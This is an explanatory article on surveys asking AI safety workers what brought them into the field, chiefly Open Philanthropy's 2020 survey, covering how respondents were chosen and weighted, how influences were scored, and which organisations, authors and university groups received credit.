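# Surveys of AI safety workers on what brought them into the field

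## What these surveys ask, and who runs them

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Since 2014, funders and research organisations have surveyed people in this field, and in the communities many of them came from, about what drew them in. Answers include books, friends, student clubs, courses and calls with a careers adviser.

These surveys are meant to explain careers like Marius Hobbhahn's. In 2015, in his first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Eight years later he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It is hard to tell whether the book made the difference, because plenty of people have read it and gone on to other work, and Hobbhahn met a great many people and ideas in those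 eight years. The obvious way to find out is to ask him. Surveys ask hundreds of people the same question, on the assumption that people can tell, years later, what changed their course.

### The field, the movement behind it and the funder

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Many of them came to the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members give to global health charities, campaign for farmed animals, or work to prevent disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. A common view among them, longtermism, is that protecting the long-run future is one of the most important things anyone can do now, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.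 This view can easily lead people to worry about AI.

Effective altruism and AI safety overlap, but they are not the same. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, an open survey of the movement, rated AI risks a top or near-top priority. They rated global health and poverty about as highly. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, which funded the two most detailed surveys.

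That funder was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Part of the money goes to field-building, which Coefficient Giving calls capacity-building. This work aims to bring people into a field and help them contribute, through fellowships, career advice, student groups, conferences and shared offices. Bergal's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

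The argument for spending money this way is that persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety research could do more good than spending the same few weeks on the research yourself. If you succeed, your friend's whole career adds to your own, and your impact nearly doubles. Bergal points out that this depends on two premises: how good your own work would have been, and how easily you can persuade people like your friend. A survey might test the second. If people choose careers so haphazardly that deliberate efforts barely influence them, a grant to a student club would achieve very little.

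More immediately, Open Philanthropy also wanted to evaluate grants it had already made. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives better-informed grantmaking as the ultimate goal of the 2020 survey. So Open Philanthropy was asking people, under its own name, about organisations it funded.

That 2020 survey covered more than AI safety. Open Philanthropy looked for people doing or considering "longtermist priority work", a loose label for whatever its longtermist staff ranked highly. In practice that meant work on risks from AI, biosecurity, and growing the effective altruism community and related communities. It also asked about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a phrase it coined to cover effective altruism, longtermism, work on global catastrophes and part of the thinking of the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning. The results therefore don't describe AI safety workers alone,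 since some respondents work on pandemics or run conferences.

### Names that recur in the answers

A small set of organisations and programmes turns up again and again:

- 80,000 Hours gives career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. The name is a rough count of the working hours in a career.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement and is behind its main conferences, EA Global (EAG) and the EAGx events that local organisers put on.
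- LessWrong is the rationalists' discussion site, where people argued about AI risk long before most researchers took it up. A new team has run it since about 2017.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning skills at workshops and worked with MIRI on programmes that introduced technical people to AI risk.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), earlier the Singularity Institute, is among the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk. Several researchers entered the field through its summer fellowships.
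- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University. It closed in 2024.
- MATS trains new safety researchers by placing them with experienced mentors. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, and older answers call it SERI MATS.

Alongside these, respondents name university groups, the student clubs for effective altruism or AI safety.

Five authors come up as often as some of the organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that has led many readers to LessWrong. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and was for some years one of the main books on risks from AI. Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" predates effective altruism but was a starting point for many effective altruists.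 It argues that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so. William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* is a popular introduction to effective altruism. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* covers catastrophes that could end humanity's prospects, including those caused by AI.

Credit for one of these names often overlaps with credit for another. For example, Yudkowsky's essays are on LessWrong, and Bostrom ran FHI. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's writing separately from LessWrong, but it had to rely on them to do so.

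### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When Bergal asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most, he named people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants, MATS, and the encouragement and money that helped him start Apollo. He did not name the book, but there is no contradiction, because where someone first encountered an idea, what got them involved, and what has most increased the good they can do are different things. The surveys have a separate question for each.

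The surveys ask about first exposure, the first time someone met the ideas, in different ways. In the EA Survey, respondents pick one source from a list. Open Philanthropy instead invited people to "tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas", and Rose then sorted the written answers by hand, which took judgement. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter novel to someone who then read it, loved it and ended up spending their evenings on LessWrong, Rose would credit the novel, reasoning that any friend could have made the remark but only that novel could have had that effect. Answers that mentioned Singer were hard to classify for a different reason. Some respondents had read his older books and essays and discovered effective altruism later, on their own, so Rose counted Singer as the introduction only when the work in question led the reader to the movement.

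An early EA Survey asked people how they first heard of effective altruism and, separately, what had mattered in "getting you into" the movement or in bringing what they did closer to its ideas. Respondents could tick several answers to the second question. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that 126 respondents first heard of effective altruism from friends, while 237 said personal contact was important in getting them into it. Many people evidently hear of the movement from a website or an article and only join after meeting someone. Others already hold its ideas when a friend tells them the movement's name.

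The question about doing good is the most ambitious. Open Philanthropy asked its 2020 respondents which factors had increased their "expected positive impact on the world", which is roughly the good their careers would do on average across the ways things might turn out. Respondents were to count only increases over the "default outcome" for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. Someone whose classmates mostly went to university should therefore leave out going to university. A supportive mother or an altruistic temperament could count, and people did list things like these. The question allows a much wider range of answers than the other two.

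A question about what has helped someone do good also picks up influences that brought nobody into the field. An employer may have greatly increased the good someone can do without having introduced them to it. The EA Survey also has a question of this type, and since 2022 it has covered only the previous 12 months. A respondent who joined in 2016 is therefore describing recent help, so a high score on this question is weak evidence about recruitment.

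### Counterfactual effect

None of these questions directly measures the counterfactual effect of an influence, which is what a funder would most like to know. That effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the influence.

A student who joins an AI safety reading group and has a research job two years later can truthfully say that the group was how she got started, however much it changed her career. Without the group, she might have gone to write software for a bank, or she might have entered the field a few months later because her flatmate was about to send her the same readings. She might also have already decided to enter the field, in which case the group just gave her pleasant company.

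Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, gave an answer that illustrates the middle case. She told Bergal that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety perhaps led her to take it seriously "like six months or something" earlier. That is a useful effect, but much smaller than being responsible for her whole career, although Brewer adds that it led to a summer fellowship.

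80,000 Hours estimates how many people BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, has brought into the field. The courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. As a cautious guess, 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If 1,000 people joined, and each was 1.1 times as likely to join as without the course, about 909 (1,000 ÷ 1.1) would have joined anyway, which leaves 91.

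If the courses had doubled everyone's chances of entering the field, the same calculation would give 500. BlueDot knows how many people graduated, but nobody can count how many of them would have entered the field anyway, so the result depends on the guess about the 10%.

Surveys leave respondents to guess what would have happened without an influence. In 2020 Open Philanthropy told people to ignore this question while they brainstormed, and said it would ask later whether another event would have had a similar effect. The "default outcome" in its main question doesn't measure this, because it compares a respondent with other people, not with the same person without the influence. For example, the classmates of the student with the helpful flatmate did not go into AI safety, so the reading group seems influential when she is compared with them, but she would have ended up in the same job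 without it.

### The surveys

Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys are the most detailed, and Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey and invites anyone who engages with effective altruism, "however loosely". This open invitation makes the EA Survey roughly ten times the size of the 2020 survey, but most of its respondents do not work full time on AI or any other cause.

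Two smaller studies look at AI safety specifically. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field, surveyed anyone interested and asked mainly what help they wanted, so the answers are more about obstacles than influences. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later counted 120 replies to that question from people in industry and academia. *How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with eleven researchers and includes a warning that they are not a random sample.

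| Year | Who ran it | Who could answer | Respondents | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 onwards | Rethink Priorities in recent rounds | Anyone engaged with effective altruism | 2,078 in 2024 | Where did you first hear of effective altruism, and what helped you get involved? |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Invited people with promising careers in longtermist priority work | 217 | What most increased your expected positive impact? |
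| Early 2021 | AI Safety Support | Anyone interested in AI safety | 120 on the question about help | What would help you? |
| About 2022 | *How to become an AI safety researcher* | Eleven researchers chosen for interview | 11 | How did you get into AI safety, and which skills matter? |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Selected people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to | 329 | Which four influences mattered most to your career? |

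## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey: who was asked and how answers were scored

Open Philanthropy wanted its 2020 survey to cover people whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good, so it selected respondents instead of issuing an open invitation like the EA Survey's. Claire Zabel, who led its grantmaking to the effective altruism community, and Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, chose whom to ask. After the answers came in, they and their advisers decided how much weight to give each person's answers. They based both decisions on guesses about how much good each person's career would do.

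### Choosing whom to ask

Open Philanthropy had a typical invitee in mind, who met four conditions:

- They did longtermist priority work or were interested in doing it.
- Open Philanthropy or its advisers thought their career had a high expected value.
- They had come to notice since mid-2017, because they were new to the field, because Open Philanthropy and its advisers had only just heard of them, or because their prospects now looked much better.
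- They knew effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find a long and personal questionnaire strange.

A few invitees did not fit all four. To find the rest, Zabel and Rose asked for suggestions from well-connected people whose judgement they trusted, in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and preventing large-scale suffering. Some advisers worked at organisations that respondents would later rate, which could have biased the list towards people those organisations had helped.

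To suggest a candidate, an adviser had to be willing, hypothetically, to give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the candidate from being permanently kept out of the field. Advisers also had to be willing to spend at least a few hours a year giving the candidate substantial help. Zabel then reviewed their suggestions, consulted a few more advisers and colleagues, and settled the list.

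Asking advisers to weigh a person against a $150,000 donation is better than asking whether the person is "promising", a word every adviser would interpret differently. But the answer still depends on what an adviser thinks $150,000 would achieve elsewhere. An adviser who thinks their second-favourite organisation already has more money than it can use would give up a donation to it for almost anybody. Open Philanthropy expected advisers to interpret the test in quite different ways, and accepted that chance played a large part in who got an invitation.

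Zabel and Rose added the mid-2017 condition to keep the answers current, because a funder planning its next grants is more interested in what 80,000 Hours has done lately than in what it did in 2012. The condition only partly worked, since respondents had first heard of EA ideas in 2015 on average. Rose infers that people often take two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. A commenter from the EA Survey was not surprised by the delay, since only about a quarter of the most engaged people in that survey had joined after 2017.

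Rose describes the sample as having "medium recency". It left out most people who discovered AI safety in 2019, because the advisers didn't know them yet, and many who were well known by 2016, because they were too established to qualify. Rose thinks most of the effects respondents described happened between 2015 and 2018. A programme that did its best work in 2011 or 2020 would therefore score badly, however good it was.

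### Who answered

The survey ran from September to November 2020. Rose, Zabel or an adviser emailed each invitee, and they tried to choose a sender the invitee already knew. Of the 242 people they invited, 217 replied (just under 90%).

The response rate was very high for such a long form. Open Philanthropy had told people to expect two hours, but Rose guesses that the median respondent took nearer three, often over several sittings, compared with about 20 minutes for the EA Survey. Length was by far the most common complaint. Open Philanthropy offered $200 for a completed form, paid to the respondent or a charity, or about $67 an hour for someone who took three hours. Open Philanthropy reports that 58% answered an optional question about how to attract people like themselves, and 64% answered another about which kinds of outreach would have helped them.

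Rose suspects that people closer to the effective altruism community were more likely to reply, since they may have felt honoured by the invitation or wanted to help the funder. But only 25 people didn't reply, so this can't have distorted the results much. For example, if half of the 217 respondents credited some programme, the share among everyone invited would be between 45%, if none of the missing 25 would have credited it, and 55%, if all of them would have. This calculation does not cover people whom nobody thought to invite.

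Respondents may not have been candid, despite the high response rate, because Open Philanthropy knew who had written each answer about its grantees. It did provide a separate anonymous form, and told respondents that even a gut feeling against an organisation was worth reporting. It also asked the leaders of several organisations covered by the survey, including 80,000 Hours, CEA, MIRI, CFAR and FHI, for advice on the questions. 80,000 Hours and CFAR later used the questionnaire for their own evaluations, but Open Philanthropy excluded the extra people surveyed for that purpose from its results.

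Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for. People heading for AI fell into three groups: technical work, AI policy, and other jobs, including forecasting and various roles at AI companies. Other respondents were heading for broader government policy, building up the effective altruism and rationalist communities, or academic research into which of the world's problems should come first. A large group had no clear destination, partly because many respondents were young, and a few of them might never do longtermist work. Around 15% had a clear interest or experience in two or more causes. Rose put each of them in one group but often found the choice arguable.

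Of the respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities as undergraduates or graduate students. Rose made the list of 15 by averaging two well-known rankings. The University of California, Berkeley, fell just outside the list, and including it would raise the 61% to 66%.

About 44% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had taken a first degree at a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, about the same as in the EA Survey. The high share from top universities gives an advantage to anything that operates mainly at such places, such as a student club at Oxford, because many respondents had a chance to come across it.

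Of the respondents, 7% had been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT has little more than a third as many undergraduates as either. Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of MIT in the 2019 EA Survey. Rose suggests that the difference between the surveys has something to do with Open Philanthropy's selectiveness, its focus on longtermists or whom it happened to know, but can't say how.

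Respondents were also much more involved in effective altruism than people who take the EA Survey, on a five-point scale worded identically in both surveys. You would expect this when organisers look for people who already know the ideas. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement at about 7.5 out of 10 on average.

### Four measures of an influence

Open Philanthropy asked these people in several ways what had helped them, and drew four measures from the answers. The order of the questions matters because respondents answered the first part of the form from memory and only later saw a list.

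They began with a short account of how they had come to longtermist work. They then brainstormed answers to the question about expected positive impact, with separate prompts for their teenage years, their life since, and people they had dealt with directly. Finally, they picked the four factors from their own notes that had mattered most. (About 20 people who tested an early version could pick five.)

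**Share of top factors** is the number of times respondents picked an influence, divided by the total number of picks, which was 867. The total includes picks unrelated to effective altruism, such as medical school, so even a very successful organisation gets a small percentage. The measure is also noisy because people named such different things. On the unweighted version, fewer than 16 picks were enough to put an organisation in third place.

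Rose counted the picks by hand and sometimes had to divide the credit. If a respondent wrote that reading two particular authors had mattered, each author got half a pick. If a respondent named their careers coach at 80,000 Hours, the organisation and the coach each got half. Rose split the credit for programmes that MIRI and CFAR ran together between the two organisations, as Anna Salamon of CFAR suggested.

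**Share of respondents mentioning an influence** comes from the same part of the form. Rose read all the brainstorming answers and noted every organisation, book, meeting place and person mentioned, including those in nobody's final four. This measure has much more data, so it is less noisy, but it counts a passing remark as much as a life-changing event.

**Impact points** come from the later part, where respondents saw a list of 34 influences, consisting of organisations, written works and places for discussion. Beside each one they ticked how it had affected their ability to do good:

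| Answer | Points if it helped | Points if it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | +10 | −10 |
| (No qualifier) | +3 | −3 |
| Slightly | +1 | −1 |

Respondents could use "helped a lot" and "hindered a lot" at most three times each. If they ticked more than one answer for the same influence, Rose averaged the points, so "slightly hindered" (−1) and "helped" (3) gave 1 point. An influence's score is its total points as a percentage of the points for all influences, including those that respondents added themselves.

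Open Philanthropy chose the values 10, 3 and 1, and Rose grants that people might disagree with them. With these values, a conference that slightly helped ten people scores the same as one that helped a single person a lot. Generous raters also get more weight. Someone who ticks "helped a lot" three times and "helped" for the other 31 influences gives out 123 points, while someone who ticks "helped a lot" three times and leaves the rest blank gives out only 30.

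**Share of top influences** comes from a question that followed the ratings. Respondents named up to three influences that had done them the most good, either from the list or by writing in their own, though only 6% of answers were write-ins. Rose divided the number of times they named each influence by the total number of answers.

These last two measures only compare the listed influences with each other. If every item on the list had been nearly useless, their scores would still add up to about 100%. The share of top factors is a better guide to how much effective altruism mattered, because it also compares the movement's organisations with parents, schools and luck. Only impact points subtract for harm, but this makes little practical difference, because negative answers accounted for less than a tenth of the points for all but a few influences.

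Respondents also rated how they felt about each influence, from very negative to very positive. Rose calculated the share of non-neutral ratings that were positive. Rose left out neutral ratings because the question had no option for "I have never had anything to do with this", and some people seemed to choose "neutral" to mean that. The share measures popularity, and someone can like an organisation that has never changed anything they did.

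The four measures of impact produce somewhat different rankings. Rose found flaws in all of them and no good way to decide which was worst, so recommends giving them roughly equal weight.

### Weighting the respondents

Each measure also has a weighted version, which counts some respondents more than others, because a programme does more for the world when it helps someone who will do far more good. Open Philanthropy weighted each respondent by its guess at the value of their career from a longtermist point of view. The weights are proportional to that value, so the careers of two people with a weight of 20 should together be worth as much as the career of one person with a weight of 40.

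A small group of advisers set the weights, including a committee that Open Philanthropy consulted on its effective altruism grants. Zabel and Rose took each person's background and career plans from the survey answers and collected comments from advisers who knew that person. One adviser then gave a weight to all 217 people, mostly without knowing them well. The others entered their own weights where they disagreed, and anyone could revise a weight after discussion. Open Philanthropy adjusted the weights to a common scale and averaged them. It gave the same weight to six people who worked for it or were close to it, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking colleagues.

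Most of the weights were below 100, and a few were much higher. Only the advisers who set them and the staff who worked on the survey have seen them, and Open Philanthropy does not plan to share them more widely. That is understandable, since few people would like to learn that a funder values their career much less than a friend's, but it means nobody outside can check the weights or try different ones.

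People who had done longtermist work for longer tended to get higher weights. They'd had more time to do something impressive, while the advisers knew little about newcomers and so assumed they would be closer to average. People who had been around for years without doing anything impressive were mostly not in the survey, because their prospects hadn't risen since 2017. The weighted results therefore lean towards whatever influenced people early on. A newer programme may have helped equally able people who had not yet had time to prove it.

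Rose stresses how uncertain the weights are, and says that some people would get quite different ones if the advisers repeated the exercise. Rose reran the analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents whose weights were 25 or lower, and the main results hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people with low weights contribute little to a weighted total. Dropping the few people with the largest weights would be a harder test.

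### How a weight can change the winner

The weighted version of impact points multiplies each rating by the weight of the person who gave it. For any influence X:

weighted share of X = sum over respondents of (weight × rating of X) ÷ the same sum added up over all influences

In a hypothetical survey, two respondents rate two influences, X and Y. Ana has a weight of 1 and Ben has a weight of 10. Ana says X helped her a lot and Y helped her slightly. Ben says X helped him slightly and Y helped him.

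| | Ana (weight 1) | Ben (weight 10) | Unweighted points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | +1 | 10 + 1 = 11 (73%) | 1×10 + 10×1 = 20 (39%) |
| Y | +1 | +3 | 1 + 3 = 4 (27%) | 1×1 + 10×3 = 31 (61%) |

X wins easily if the two people count equally, but Y wins when their answers are weighted. Ben's "helped" is then worth 30 points, three times as much as Ana's "helped a lot". This is right if Ben's career will do ten times as much good as Ana's. But if the advisers had given Ben a weight of 4, X would have won by 14 points to 13. With 217 respondents, a single guess about someone's weight matters much less, although the few people with very large weights still have a lot of influence.

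The multiplication also makes sense only if respondents took "helped a lot" to mean a large boost relative to what they would otherwise have achieved. Someone who expects to do an enormous amount of good might instead choose that answer because even a small boost to their career would matter a lot to the world. The importance of their career would then count twice, once in the rating and again in the weight.

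In Open Philanthropy's survey, the weighted and unweighted results differed moderately. Influences that had helped many respondents had generally also helped those with high weights. The clearest exception was the AI company OpenAI, which scored much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had helped them. If a job at a leading AI company is one reason for a high weight, hiring people raises the company's score, even if those people would have done just as much good elsewhere.

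When Rose calculated impact points separately for each local effective altruism group, weighting also raised university groups' share of the points from 64% to 76%. After reading respondents' other answers, Rose changed the ratings behind these figures for eight of the 155 people who had had contact with a group. For example, one "helped" became "slightly helped" because the group hardly featured in that person's account of their life.

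Rose prefers the weighted versions for readers who want to know about effects on the world and trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of careers. Readers who don't trust it can use the unweighted versions, at least for the published influences. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, with rounded percentages, because it feared that a full ranking would damage the organisations at the bottom more than the evidence justified. People who thought the unpublished results would help their work could ask to see more.

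Rose did no significance testing because no question had more than 217 answers. A commenter objected that this understated what the data could show. If 200 people each rate ten things, an analyst has 2,000 ratings and can use them to adjust for some people rating more generously than others. The commenter also thought the small sample was less of a problem than it looked, because Open Philanthropy seemed to have reached a large share of the small group it wanted to survey.

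## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey: what respondents credited

Respondents picked the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do, and their 867 answers varied widely. Some named an event, such as conversations with a particular person. Others named the "EA community" as a whole, or a trait they had always had, such as altruism.

Open Philanthropy could match about 38% of the answers to a specific person or to one of the 34 influences on its list. Another 11% clearly had to do with effective altruism or related ideas but were too vague to match, such as "conversations with EAs". The remaining 51% or so were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

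The 38% and the 11% add up to 49%, but that total counts every specific person as part of the movement. Specific people account for 12 of the 38 points, and Rose guessed that up to 5 of those 12 were for people unconnected to the movement. The movement's share is therefore about 45–50%, or roughly two of the average respondent's four picks. Weighting the respondents barely changed this.

About half of what respondents thought had mattered most had no obvious link to the movement. That is more than you might expect, since Open Philanthropy had looked for people who knew the movement, and they all knew that one of its funders was asking.

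The 45–50% does not measure the share of respondents' achievements that the movement caused, though. Someone may have listed both their mother and an essay by Singer because their mother's kindness had made them open to the essay's argument. Each counts as one pick, although neither might have been enough alone.

### Organisations, people and writing

Most of the credit that Open Philanthropy could match went to organisations. The first column of figures below gives the range across the different measures for the 34 listed influences only. The second column adds specific people and uses only the top-factor answers, because the questions about the list did not cover individuals.

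| Kind of influence | Share among listed influences | Share when specific people count too |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups, forums and other meeting places | 10–20% | about 10% |

The second column divides up only the matched 38% of answers. Organisations' 40% therefore comes to about 15% of everything respondents named.

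"Specific people" are those a respondent had dealt with directly, for example through advice or introductions. Someone persuaded by Singer's essays would count toward the share for writing. Rose reports that some individuals had done about as much for respondents in this way as whole organisations had. Rose is less confident in this result than in the others because far fewer questions allowed a comparison between people and organisations.

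The boundary between the two is also blurry. Someone who credits a job at a research institute with changing their life may be thinking of one colleague who read all their drafts, so the 30% for people could easily be too low.

The split also depends on which question was asked. Organisations got about 10 percentage points more when respondents chose their three best influences with the list in front of them than on the other measures, and Rose isn't sure why.

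Student clubs did very well despite the low figure for groups and forums. All local and university groups were a single entry on the list of 34, and Open Philanthropy reports that respondents named groups more often than any other entry when they gave their top factors from memory.

### The highest scorers

Seven of the 34 influences did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- CEA, mostly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences
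- local and university groups
- FHI
- Bostrom's writing
- Yudkowsky's writing
- Singer's writing

Three of the seven are each the work of a single author. Respondents credited each author's writing with helping them at least as much as some organisations had. Bostrom contributed to two of the seven because he also headed FHI. Open Philanthropy did not adjust the scores for size or cost, so a large organisation has an advantage over a small one that helped each person just as much.

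OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong formed a second tier. They matched or beat the first seven on some measures and came well behind on others. CFAR's influence came partly from its own workshops and partly from the AI safety programmes it supported or ran with MIRI. The survey listed LessWrong twice, once for the years before 2017 and once for the site under its new team. Open Philanthropy combined the two when assigning tiers, so neither version would necessarily be in the second tier by itself.

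OpenAI's place in the second tier depends on the high weights of its employees, who tended to credit it. As an invented example, suppose that five OpenAI employees, each with a weight of 150, say that OpenAI helped them a lot (10 points each), while fifty other people, each with a weight of 30, say that a certain blog helped them (3 points each). The blog wins by 150 points to 50 without weights, but OpenAI wins by 7,500 to 4,500 once the points are multiplied by the weights.

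An employer's score also means something different from a student club's. A researcher might have been committed to AI safety for years before joining OpenAI, and credit the company with giving them the colleagues and computers to do the work. Rose adds that in some cases the credit may belong to particular people or small teams inside the company. The survey took place shortly before a group of employees left OpenAI and formed Anthropic, so some respondents might have credited a different employer if asked a year later.

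Open Philanthropy was also on the list, and it came first or second when respondents could see the list. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore this result. Respondents may have been crediting Open Philanthropy for other items on the list that it had funded, and they knew it would read their answers.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether its list had left out anything important. Respondents named many unlisted things from memory, but hardly any came up often. The closest to a surprise was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog that explains big topics at length, which mattered to just a few respondents. Rose thinks a few of the listed items should have been left off because they mattered to so few people.

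This suggests that Open Philanthropy knew its field well, but it had found its respondents through its own advisers, who probably moved in the same circles as the organisations on the list. Someone who had come to AI safety through a community unknown to the funder would have been much less likely to be invited.

### What Open Philanthropy kept back

Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure, to protect low scorers, so outsiders cannot see how close the other influences came to the top seven. To interpret a low score, a reader would need to know how Open Philanthropy chose its respondents and when the organisation's programmes were busiest.

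The funder left out other results because they would have made it hard to protect respondents' privacy, because they didn't contribute to the main conclusions, or because sharing them seemed to have downsides, which Rose doesn't specify. These results are in a longer, private version of the report. Rose says the public version is meant to convey the main conclusions, not to let readers redo the analysis.

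This is a reasonable way to treat small organisations that had not asked for a public ranking, but it means outsiders have to take some of the most interesting findings on trust, including how unequal the scores were.

### A 40-fold gap

Respondents gave impact points to all 34 listed influences. The top influence got about 40 times as many points as the bottom one, but no more than 10% of the total. An equal split would have given each influence just under 3%, so the top one got at most about three and a half times an equal share.

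Before the survey, Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done more than 100 times as much for respondents as the others. The differences in scores were smaller than that on all four measures, so Open Philanthropy changed its mind.

The scoring may have hidden some of the difference, though. A helpful influence could get only 1 to 10 points, so a respondent couldn't rate one more than ten times as highly as another. If a workshop persuaded someone to leave a bank and become a safety researcher, and a blog gave them one useful idea, the workshop might have mattered hundreds of times more to them but could get at most ten times the points.

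The choice of items probably narrowed the gap too. Open Philanthropy tried to list the things most likely to have influenced people, and largely succeeded. A list that also included failed reading groups and abandoned newsletters would have had many more scores near zero.

The ratio between the best and worst scores is also sensitive to small changes in the worst score. If the best influence had 1,200 points and the worst had 30, one more "helped a lot" for the worst would cut the ratio from 40 to 30. It is safer to conclude that several well-known efforts each helped many respondents, and that no single one accounted for most of the help. The scores don't account for cost, so they can't settle whether a funder should spread its money evenly.

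### Where the negative reactions fell

Respondents also said how they felt about each influence, and most felt positive about most of them. For many influences, no one expressed a negative feeling. Ratings fell in a narrow range apart from a few low outliers, which is one reason Open Philanthropy did not publish a top ten for this question.

Rose classed 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. The clearest pattern was that respondents, on average, reported negative feelings about these more often than about the others. They also said more often that rationalist influences had hindered them, but this difference was smaller because people reported harm less often than dislike.

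There were exceptions in both directions. Some rationalist organisations and pieces of writing scored very well. One rationalist influence scored badly, but so few people expressed any feeling about it that this could be chance. The lowest score was for an influence that Open Philanthropy did not name and Rose did not class as rationalist. Only 17% of the non-neutral feelings about it were positive, after weighting respondents.

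These figures count how many people felt negatively, not how strongly, so ten people who found a forum mildly irritating lower its score as much as ten who had a miserable time there. An influence can also divide opinion and still do a lot of good overall. Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong and CFAR, all central to the rationalist community, were among the ten strongest influences.

The figures also do not show why rationalist influences drew more criticism. They probably understate criticism of these and every other influence on the list, because the survey would have missed anyone whom a workshop had put off the subject entirely.

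### Local and university groups

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local effective altruism group, and together they named 66 groups. Most of these belonged to a university or a city, such as Yale EA and EA London, and a few met to discuss one topic, such as AI safety. The 66 were a minority of existing groups, since the *EA Groups Survey 2020* covered 222 local groups, around 95% of those its organisers knew about. Rationalist meetups are not included here because they had their own entry on the list of 34.

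A few of the 66 groups got most of the points. The rows in this table overlap. For example, Oxford's group is also a university group.

| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 64% | 76% |
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| Groups at a top-15 university | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

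The last row includes four separate groups at Harvard. Groups at the other eleven top universities together received only 12% of the points, or 8% when weighted. Berkeley, just off the list, would have added 4 percentage points to the weighted figure for top universities, half as much as those eleven combined. Open Philanthropy withheld the names of some of the highest-scoring groups to protect respondents' anonymity.

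Rose suggests that groups at universities like Princeton and MIT might have room to do much more, since a better group at MIT could perhaps help as many future researchers as Oxford's has. This is plausible, but the comparison is unfair because the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had existed for much longer, while some at other top universities started in 2016 or later. People took years to come to the advisers' attention, so a group that started in 2017 had almost no time to produce researchers the advisers would know about.

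Rose found that MIT had nearly as many respondents as Oxford or Cambridge, despite having far fewer undergraduates, so an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's and Cambridge's.

So the four universities whose groups got most of the credit produced respondents at only about half the rate of two universities whose groups got much less credit. This is the opposite of what you would expect if groups were the main thing that turned undergraduates into respondents.

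This doesn't necessarily mean that groups do little. MIT attracts people with technical skills that AI safety needs, and the advisers may have known more people from MIT. Groups also help graduate students, and many respondents did graduate work at Oxford, where FHI was based. Still, MIT students were evidently entering the field without much help from a local group, so a better group would have less to add.

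A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Some said the group had helped them because organising it drew them further into the ideas. Students who start a club are already keen, so it is hard to know how much the club changed their plans. But running one can teach them to manage people, which an ordinary member would not learn by attending. The benefits to organisers are therefore a poor guide to the benefits to members. The respondents were also probably only a small fraction of the people who had ever belonged to these groups.

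### How respondents first met the ideas

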